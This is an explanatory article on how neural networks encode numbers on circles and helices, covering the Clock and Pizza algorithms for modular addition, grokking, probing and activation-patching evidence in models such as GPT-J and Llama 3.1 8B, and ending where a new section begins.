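# Circular and helical number encodings in neural networks, and what they offer for auditing numerical reasoning

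## What does it mean for a network to store a number on a circle?

A neural network stores information about its input, such as the value of the number 17 in a sentence, as patterns in the lists of numbers it computes with. It could store that value along a line, with 17 slightly further in some direction than 16. Networks often use circles as well. In a *circular encoding*, a number's position on the circle represents its remainder after division by some fixed amount, much as a clock face shows the hour but not the day. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, combine several such circles with a line that represents the number's size, and researchers call the combined shape a *generalized helix*.

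Most of the detailed evidence comes from small networks trained on a single arithmetic task and from open language models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Developers of open models publish these parameters, so anyone can run the models and inspect or alter their internal states.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as *tokens*, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an *activation*. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries.

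Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two main parts. *Attention* moves information between tokens: in "6 + 8 =", it brings the values of 6 and 8 to the equals sign, where the answer has to appear. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token's activation separately, through many simple units called neurons. Both parts add their output to a running total, the *residual stream*:

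activation after layer *l* = activation after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of individual parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this as central to this kind of analysis. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A *single forward pass* is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token without written working or a calculator.

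Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split numbers differently. Llama 3's tokenizer has one token for each integer from 0 to 999, as Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Convergent Evolution*. It cuts longer numbers from the left into groups of three digits, according to *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. Alibaba's Qwen models split numbers into single digits. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) states this rule, and Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) found it in Qwen3.8 in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*.

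These choices determine where a model can store a value. For 347, Llama 3 has one activation that can hold the whole number, while Qwen has three and must assemble the value from them. When producing a three-digit answer, Llama 3 must determine every digit in one pass, while Qwen needs to determine only the next digit. A finding about circles in Llama 3.1 8B therefore may not apply to Qwen.

### Remainders as angles

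Modular arithmetic is arithmetic on remainders. Dividing 17 by 5 leaves 2, so 17 is 2 *modulo* 5. We can draw this by wrapping the number line around a circle so that it returns to its starting point every T steps. T is the *period*, and the number *a* lands at an angle of 360° × *a*/T, or 2π*a*/T in radians. If the circle has radius 1, the point's coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. A sine or cosine of a number, taken with a fixed period, is called a *Fourier feature*, after the mathematician Joseph Fourier, who built complicated curves out of sine and cosine waves.

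Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from a company that studies the internals of AI models, places the number 17 on four circles. With the angles and coordinates filled in, the result is this:

| Period | Remainder of 17 | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | 0.48 | 0.88 |

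The period-2 "circle" is really two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. The period-10 circle gives the last digit.

Mathematicians call schemes of this type residue number systems. Their usual attraction is range. *Triangular lattice neurons may implement an advanced numeral system*, a paper on how rats' brains might record location, gives an example in which five remainders, with divisors of about 16, can distinguish 1,007,760 numbers. The divisors 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 achieve this because no two of them share a common factor. Some of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 do share factors, and the combination repeats after 100, the same range as the largest circle alone, so the small circles must add something other than range.

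Addition on circles is rotation. To add 8 to 6, start at the angle for 6 and turn through the angle for 8:

| Period | 6 | 8 | Sum on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (0°) | 0 (0°) | 0 (0°) |
| 5 | 1 (72°) | 3 (216°) | 4 (288°) |
| 10 | 6 (216°) | 8 (288°) | 4 (504° − 360° = 144°) |
| 100 | 6 (21.6°) | 8 (28.8°) | 14 (50.4°) |

A network that stores coordinates can't add angles directly, so it needs the trigonometric identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, or something equivalent. For 6 + 8 on the period-10 circle, this gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, which is the cosine of 144°, the angle for 4. Researchers call this method of addition the Clock algorithm.

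The period-10 circle gives the last digit of 14, which narrows the candidates to 4, 14, 24 and so on up to 94, and the period-100 circle then identifies 14. A network can do the same by scoring every candidate answer. Each circle contributes the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the computed position, and the network adds the four cosines. The right answer, 14, scores 4.00. Its neighbours 13 and 15 score only 1.12, because they have the wrong parity and are well away from 14 on the circles of period 5 and 10. The next-highest score after 14 is 3.81, for 4 and 24, so with equal weights on the circles, this readout is most vulnerable to errors of exactly ten.

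### The generalized helix

All four circles give 14 and 114 the same position. A straight-line component separates them, and adding one produces the form that Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B:

B(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/T₁), sin(2π*a*/T₁), …, cos(2π*a*/Tₖ), sin(2π*a*/Tₖ)]

The first entry is *a* itself, which grows without repeating and so gives the number's size. Each cosine and sine pair after it gives the number's position on one circle. With periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the list has nine entries, and for 17 it is [17, −1.00, 0.00, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, 0.48, 0.88].

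An activation in GPT-J has 4,096 entries and B(*a*) has only nine, so the researcher models the activation as *C* times B(*a*), where *C* is a table of weights fitted to the data. Each of the nine columns of *C* is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of B(*a*) sets how far the activation extends along that direction. With one circle, the formula traces an ordinary corkscrew, because the point moves forward along the line as it goes round. With four circles, the curve needs nine dimensions and can't be pictured, but it is still called a helix. It is an example of a *representation manifold*, a curve or surface in activation space along which a value is thought to vary.

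### Why small circles help

If activations were exact, either the period-100 circle or the straight line would be enough to identify every number from 0 to 99. But activations carry a lot of information besides the number, and the rest can act as noise when reading the number.

Suppose each coordinate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a decoder picks the number whose position is nearest. On a line from −1 to 1, a hundred evenly spaced numbers are 0.02 apart, and the decoder is wrong more than nine times in ten. On a period-100 circle of radius 1, neighbouring numbers are 0.06 apart, and the decoder is wrong about three times in four. On a period-10 circle of the same radius, neighbouring digits are 0.62 apart, and the decoder gets the last digit wrong about once in 500 tries.

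The large circle's reading is typically off by one or two, which is too rough to give the last digit but good enough to tell 14 from 4 and 24. Taking the last digit from the small circle and the rough size from the large one reduces the failure rate to about one in 250. A second copy of the large circle would add the same number of coordinates as the small circle, two, but a decoder that averaged the two copies would still be wrong about two times in three.

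The noise level here is invented, and no one has settled whether this is why models keep small circles. Goodfire calls it "something of an open question" and suspects the reason is that large circles are imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark make a similar conjecture, comparing the helix to decimal digits and a line alone to a slide rule. Their preliminary results also suggest that GPT-J would add considerably less accurately if it relied only on its straight-line component.

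### How researchers test for a circle

A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for circles in Llama 3.1 8B by training two probes for each period, one to output the sine of the answer's angle and one to output the cosine. When both succeed, researchers can read the answer's position on that circle from the activations.

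That is a stronger finding than a periodic pattern in the activations. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and found clear period-10 patterns in the number tokens of all of them. The pattern was stronger in an LSTM, an older design, than in the transformer, yet a simple probe for the last digit did no better than chance on the LSTM.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a powerful enough probe can compute the quantity on its own. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) examined Gemma and Mistral, which write answers digit by digit,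 as they produced the hundreds digit of a sum. Probes for the units digit stayed below 24% accuracy in every layer, and the paper concludes that the models disregard that digit at this point. This may well be right, but a different probe might have found the digit.

A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use, which matters when its answer is wrong. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and found that probes could often recover the correct digit from the activations even where the model wrote a wrong one.

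To show that a model uses an encoding, researchers have to change its activations and see how the output responds. In *activation patching*, they copy an activation from one run into another. For example, they might run the model on "17 + 25 =" and save the activation at the token 17, then run it on "12 + 25 =" and replace the activation at the token 12 with the saved one. If the output moves from 37 to 42, the pasted activation carries the value that the model adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark used a more precise test, pasting in the matching point on their fitted helix instead of the saved activation, which excluded anything the helix formula doesn't capture. If the logit for the first run's answer still rises, the helix contains something the model uses.

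In *ablation*, the experimenter instead overwrites part of an activation with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and checks whether the answer breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching good activations into a bad run shows what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while damaging a good run shows what is necessary to maintain it. If two parts of a model could each supply the last digit, deleting either one alone would change nothing, and someone who ran only ablations might conclude that neither part matters.

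Interventions also have limits. A patching result applies to the kind of prompt tested, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn against generalising further. A test on sums below 100, for example, doesn't show how a model handles invoices. The measured effect of one component can also depend on the state of the others. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed this in GPT-2, an early and much smaller language model, where some components looked more important than they were and others went undetected. Even a mechanism that passes these tests rarely explains all of the behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that the parts researchers identify typically explain 60–80% of the variation.

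Someone auditing a model that handles payments, drug doses or code would want to know whether they can use these circles to predict which numbers the model will get wrong. If they can't, they would want to know whether a monitor that reads the activations could catch a wrong number as the model writes it.

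## How do small networks add with circles?

Researchers first found circular encodings in networks that do nothing but modular addition. Such a network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, each from 0 to *p* − 1, and has to output *a* + *b* modulo *p*. It receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so the input doesn't indicate that 8 is one more than 7. Researchers train it on some of the *p*² possible pairs and test it on the rest. The findings below come from these networks, most with one to four layers, and don't necessarily apply to language models.

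The task attracted attention because of a delay in learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that a network could fit its training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones, then reach perfect accuracy on the new ones much later in training. They called this *grokking*.

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and examined its *embeddings*, the activations it assigns to the 53 numbers before any calculation, at different stages of training. When the network had only memorised its training pairs, a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings had no visible order. By the time accuracy on new pairs became perfect, the numbers lay on a circle.

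Liu and colleagues use a simpler network, which adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to an MLP, to explain why order of this kind helps. Suppose the network has learned from training that 6 + 8 is 14. If the embeddings are evenly spaced, those of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8, so the MLP receives the same input and gives 14 for a pair that wasn't in its training data. The delay before generalising isn't essential. When Liu and colleagues trained the transformer with dropout, a standard remedy for memorisation that here meant randomly switching off many of its units, it generalised in under 1,000 steps and the grokking disappeared.

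### The Clock algorithm

A circle in the embeddings doesn't explain how the network adds. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer does it. The model had four attention heads (units of attention that work in parallel) and 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained it to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

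The network's embeddings contained several circles, which differ in *frequency*. A circle of frequency *k* goes round *k* times as the number runs from 0 to *p*, so its period is *p*/*k*. Of the 56 distinct frequencies available modulo 113, the network relied on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Frequency 14, for example, has a period of about 8.07. Because 113 is prime, none of these periods is a whole number, so none of the circles gives an exact remainder the way a period-10 circle gives the last digit.

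For each frequency, write *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The calculation then has three steps.

1. The embedding turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* into cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. Attention and the MLP combine these into the position of the sum:

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. The output weights give every candidate answer *c* a score:

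   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

   The network adds these scores over all its frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is the answer.

Step 2 needs multiplication, and a transformer has no dedicated part for that, but attention can supply it. An attention head takes a weighted average of values from the two number tokens. In this network, the weights rose and fell with the sines and cosines of *a* and *b*, so a weight times a value is a product of two waves. Two of the four heads worked this way, and the other two seem only to have amplified the embeddings. Step 3 needs no further multiplication between inputs, because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants for each candidate and the network can store them in its output weights.

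Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2, with frequencies 1 and 2. At frequency 1, the number 5 sits at 257.1° and has coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), while 4 sits at 205.7° and has coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The identities in step 2 give

cosine: (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) = −0.22

sine: (−0.97 × −0.90) + (−0.22 × −0.43) = 0.97

which is the position of 2, at 102.9°. At frequency 2 every angle doubles, and the same calculation gives (−0.90, −0.43), again the position of 2 on that circle. The scores are:

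| Candidate *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Different wrong answers score close to the right one at the second frequency, so adding it increases the lead to 1.60.

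Having several frequencies matters much more modulo 113. At frequency 14, a step of 8 is almost one full turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 out of 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer's scores add up to 1.40, compared with 5 for the right answer.

### Does the network depend on its circles?

The formulas fit the trained network closely. Of the 512 neurons, 433 followed an expression built from sines and cosines of a single frequency and their products, and a weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. Nanda and colleagues also altered the network and measured its *loss*, which is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to the right answer and 4.73 when it spreads the probability evenly over 113 answers.

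| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP that carry the five sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions made the network perform worse than random guessing, while removing nearly everything else improved its performance slightly. Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting parameters, showed the same pattern with three or four key frequencies each, but the frequencies differed from network to network.

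Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, ran a similar test on a larger scale. They trained 20 transformers of almost the same design, again modulo 113, but each learned addition in two invented languages with separate symbols for every number. For each network and language, they picked the five strongest frequencies in the MLP. When they kept only the matching Fourier components of the MLP's activations, together with the average activation, accuracy stayed at 100%. When they removed those components and kept the rest, accuracy fell by 99.2 percentage points on average, to about chance. In networks that also had to learn which of two numbers is larger, keeping only the five components gave 94% accuracy on addition, and the figure varied much more from one network to another.

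Removing any large part of a network might break it, so it is useful to compare removing the strongest frequencies with removing random ones. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) does this for addition modulo 31, which has only 15 frequencies. Removing the strongest frequencies did more damage than removing the same number at random, in every network and for every number from 2 to 14. The number of strongest frequencies needed to recover 95% of a network's accuracy averaged 6.7 after ordinary training and 9.3 after training with an alternative learning rule called DFC. So the number of circles that matter depends on the training method as well as the task.

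Nanda and colleagues used the same interventions to find out when the circles formed. At intervals during training, they measured the loss with only the five frequencies used by the final network kept, and again with only those five removed. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, its ordinary training and test losses barely changed, but removing the five frequencies raised the loss more and more, because the network was relying more on the circular mechanism and less on memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only in the third phase, which lasted until about pass 14,000, when the network lost what it had memorised.

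Weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the network's parameters, drove this. The circular solution needs smaller parameters than a table of memorised answers, and these networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar penalty. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe the leading explanation as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit that differ in efficiency. Test accuracy improved suddenly, but well after the mechanism behind the improvement had formed, so anyone watching only accuracy would have dated the change too late.

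### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked what happens if attention can't multiply. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and, in one version, fixed the attention so that both numbers always received equal weight. This network could only add the two embeddings before the MLP, but it still learned circles and reached 100% accuracy.

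Their explanation begins with the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. By standard identities, its coordinates are

½(cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*)) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

½(sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*)) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

In each line, the first factor depends only on the difference and sets the midpoint's distance from the centre, while the second depends only on the sum and sets its direction. On a clock face, 1 + 1 and 7 + 7 both leave 2 modulo 12. The midpoint of the first pair is at 1 o'clock and the midpoint of the second is directly opposite, at 7 o'clock. Every other pair with the same remainder has its midpoint on the line between them. Each answer therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc, hence the name *Pizza*.

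To find the right pair of slices, the network has to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values do this, and they are easy for an MLP made of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones: |*x*| is ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The network also has to double the angle, since the midpoint's direction gives only half the angle of the sum. The approximation

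|cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*

does both jobs. It is exact at every multiple of 45° and off by at most 0.17 in between. Putting the midpoint's coordinates in place of cos *t* and sin *t* gives approximately |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)). The same operation on axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. Scoring the candidates as before then produces

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

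This score is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and the factor is zero when they are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so no later step can tell the first pair's sum, 8, from the second's, 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs get scores so weak that a little noise can change the answer.

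The remainder 2 modulo 7 again serves as an example. Four pairs produce it, ignoring order. The Clock with frequencies 1 and 2 gives all four the same scores, 2.00 for the right answer and 0.40 for the runner-up. The Pizza formula doesn't:

| Pair | Factor, frequency 1 | Factor, frequency 2 | Right answer | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 4 + 5 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.52 | 0.42 |
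| 0 + 2 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 3 + 6 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.36 |

On the frequency-1 circle alone, the correct answer to 3 + 6 would lead the next-highest answer by only 0.08. The second circle places 3 and 6 close together and raises the lead to 0.76. With both circles, the smallest lead is 0.51, for 0 + 2, so the second circle reduces the unevenness between pairs but doesn't remove it.

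Zhong and colleagues saw this repair in their trained network. When they kept only one circle from its embeddings, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors were concentrated at particular differences between *a* and *b*. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. The embeddings also contained three fainter circles, each turning at twice the rate of one of the main three, so numbers on opposite sides of a main circle were almost at the same point on the corresponding fainter one. With all six circles, accuracy was 100%. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to reach 100%, and when it was reduced to one circle, its errors did not depend on the difference in this way.

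### Telling the two apart

Both networks get every sum right, so Zhong and colleagues needed measures other than accuracy to tell them apart. One measure compares gradients, which give the effect of a tiny change in an embedding on a logit. In the Pizza algorithm, only the average of the two embeddings matters, so changing the embedding of *a* has the same effect as making the same change to that of *b*. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the network with fixed attention scored 99.4% and the one with ordinary attention scored 33.4%.

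The other measure, *distance irrelevance*, tests whether the logit of the right answer depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. It is near 0 when the difference explains almost all the variation and near 1 when it explains almost none. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85. After the researchers isolated one circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

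They then trained many networks with attention set at different points between fixed and ordinary. Networks near the fixed end gave Pizza-like measurements and those near the ordinary end gave Clock-like ones, with a fairly sharp change in between. In wider networks, the change came closer to the ordinary end. Some networks near the boundary may use both Clock circles and Pizza circles.

### Is there one general account?

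If two such small networks can differ this much, finding the mechanism in one might reveal little about others. Several groups have therefore looked for a description that covers them all.

The first attempt came from group theory, the mathematics of operations that can be combined and undone, such as rotations or reorderings of a list. Modular addition is one of the simplest cases. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks represent each operation as a matrix and combine operations by multiplying the matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method reduces to the Clock. This account explained 95–99% of the variation in the logits of eight networks trained on addition modulo 113 or 118, but 46–68% in three networks trained on the rotations and reflections of a 59-sided polygon.

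Stander and colleagues disputed it in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They studied networks trained under the same conditions to combine reorderings of a list, and found a mechanism based on *cosets*. Modulo 6, grouping numbers by their remainder after division by 3 gives the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. For reorderings, one coset might contain all those that move the first item to third place. A network that identifies several cosets containing the answer can find the answer where they overlap, without multiplying matrices.

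In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) extended the coset idea to modular addition. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, the result behind residue number systems. For example, the numbers from 0 to 90 that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on. Those that leave remainder 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists.

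A prime modulus such as 113 has no divisors except 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues replaced exact cosets with approximate ones, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one circle. On the frequency-14 circle, a step of 8 is nearly a full turn, so the numbers 0, 8, 16, 105 and 97 are neighbours. A neuron tuned to that part of the circle responds to all of them, most strongly to those nearest its peak. Neurons at another frequency respond to a different set, and adding the neurons' outputs singles out the number that belongs to all the sets.

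This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, the formula in their theorem implies that six randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the right answer leads every other by more than a tenth of its own score. That is close to the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. In trained networks, the number of frequencies followed a logarithmic curve over a wide range of moduli, both prime and composite. McCracken and colleagues could also replace neurons with fitted waves in networks of up to four layers, usually without losing accuracy.

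Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings are an exception. They learn every available frequency instead of a handful, and the paper doesn't explain why. The theory also assumes that each neuron learns a single frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports this in a network with 1,024 neurons trained on addition modulo 15, but *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a neuron trained on its own doesn't always do so. Because the theory covers both Clock and Pizza networks, it doesn't predict which pairs of inputs will have weak scores, unlike the Pizza formula.

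In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, some of the same researchers (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) later questioned whether the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. They downloaded two of Zhong's trained networks, one of each type, and plotted what the MLP neurons of one frequency receive for every pair of inputs. Both plots showed the filled disc of the Pizza algorithm, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. In both networks, the neurons were also most active when *a* and *b* were close together on the circle. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

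The line between the two can blur because an MLP that receives only a sum can still do some of the multiplying that Nanda and colleagues attributed to attention. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that a trained two-layer network kept perfect accuracy when the researchers replaced its ReLU with |*x*| or with *x*². Squaring cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*) produces the term 2 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*), one of the products the Clock needs. The two types of network did still behave differently on Zhong's measures, which describe the output logits, whereas the shared disc describes what enters the MLP.

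Even if the Clock and the Pizza turn out to be versions of one method, equally accurate networks can add in different ways. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring), in networks that pass the two embeddings to the MLP side by side instead of adding them. Many networks have no clean circles. Among the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% passed their strict test for circular embeddings, and among those with two to four layers the share was 6–12%. In some of the others the numbers lay along a line or a more tangled curve, and no one has worked out in detail how those networks add. Different mechanisms can also have different weak points. In a Pizza network with few circles, the sums closest to failure are those of numbers on opposite sides of a circle, while the Clock formula gives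 those sums the same margin as any others.

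## Do language models encode numbers on circles and helices, and why?

Circles are obviously useful in a network that only does modular addition. Language models also represent number tokens with periodic patterns, even though their training never explicitly requires them to compute a remainder. They learn from ordinary text, where most numbers are prices, dates and quantities.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found these patterns by applying a Fourier transform to the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on, in order. The transform splits a sequence into waves of different periods and measures the strength of each. In many pretrained models, the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 were especially strong.

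They also tested whether the embeddings help with addition, using GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. After further training on sums of numbers up to 260, it answered 99.74% of held-out questions correctly. The same network, trained on the sums from random starting parameters, was less accurate and didn't develop the short-period waves. When the researchers gave this network the pretrained embeddings at the start, it answered every test question correctly. Those embeddings contain more than waves, so the experiment doesn't show that the waves alone made the difference.

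A periodic pattern also doesn't guarantee that the number can be read from it. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tried to read whole numbers from the activations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model the numbers up to 2,000 and trained one probe per digit to output that digit's angle on a circle, which for 375 means 108°, 252° and 180°. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers, tested them on the other 200, and counted a number as correct only if every digit was right. Averaged over the layers from the third onwards, the probes recovered 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral.

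The same method did much worse in other bases. The probes recovered 67% and 72% of numbers in base 5, and no more than 16% in any base besides 5 and 10. Small bases are at a disadvantage because they need more digits (a number near 2,000 has 11 in binary and only four in decimal), but this doesn't fully explain the gap. The same number also has four digits in base 9, where the probes recovered just 7–8% of numbers. Mistral's tokenizer gives every digit its own token, which might encourage a digit-by-digit encoding, but the result was almost the same for Llama, whose tokenizer gives 375 a single token.

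To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change it by 5. For example, flipping the tens digit in "375 + 0 =" should produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable edit along a straight line produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The circles evidently hold some of the information Llama uses about a number's value. Most edits still failed to produce the exact number, perhaps because the model also represents the number in other forms, or because it had already passed on some of the information before the edit at layer 3.

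### Fitting the helix

The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted has a circle of period 100 instead of a circle for the tens digit, but probing can hardly distinguish the two. On the period-100 circle, the numbers 30 to 39 have angles from 108° to 140.4°. A probe that rotates these angles back by 16.2° places all ten numbers within 16.2° of 108°, the angle for the digit 3 on the tens-digit circle. Neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so rounding to the nearest digit always gives 3. The digit circles and the helix may therefore be two descriptions of the same encoding.

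Kantamneni and Tegmark took a Fourier transform of GPT-J's first-layer activations for the numbers 0 to 360 and found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. The activations varied most along a direction that tracked the number's size, with a sharp jump at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. The researchers fitted their helix only to the numbers 0 to 99.

Choosing the periods took some judgement. The period-2 wave was prominent when they analysed 360 numbers and disappeared when they analysed 361. They included period 100 because its wave was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. They then fitted the helix in four steps:

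1. Run the model on sums *a* + *b* and save the activation at the token *a* at each layer.
2. Reduce each activation from 4,096 entries to 100 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most.
3. Use linear regression to find the weights that best turn the helix formula's entries, nine of them with four circles, into those 100 entries.
4. Reverse the reduction, which gives every number a point on the helix in the full activation space.

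The researchers tested the fit by patching the helix point for *a* into a run with a different first number and measuring how much the logit of the answer to *a* + *b* rose, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. They compared the helix with the saved activation itself, its nine leading principal components, the four circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. They repeated the test on five other tasks. The table gives the largest rise that each alternative produced at any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the largest rise from the saved activation.

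| Task | PCA | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| *a* − 23 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| *a* modulo 2 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| *a* × 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

The percentages for *a* modulo 2 are less informative because even the saved activation raised the logit by only about 1. For addition, the helix comes closest to matching the saved activation's effect. PCA is a demanding comparison because it picks its directions from the data without assuming any shape. The helix can beat it only because the directions in which activations vary most aren't exactly the ones that matter for addition. Leaving out the line reduced the effect only slightly, so most of the effect came from the circles.

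In the last three rows, PCA outperforms the helix. One of these tasks only requires the model to copy *a*, so the shortfall isn't limited to harder arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J's representations of numbers may have structure that the helix leaves out.

To check whether the nine-term formula was flexible enough to fit any hundred points, the researchers assigned the numbers to the helix in random order and fitted it again. Patching in the resulting points had no meaningful effect. They also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, and it still beat PCA. Removing the helix's directions from GPT-J's activations impaired addition about as much as removing the whole activation. Patching gave similar results in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For sums of two numbers below 100, this is strong evidence that the models use something close to the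 fitted helix at the input tokens, regardless of how they then add the numbers.

### Lines or waves?

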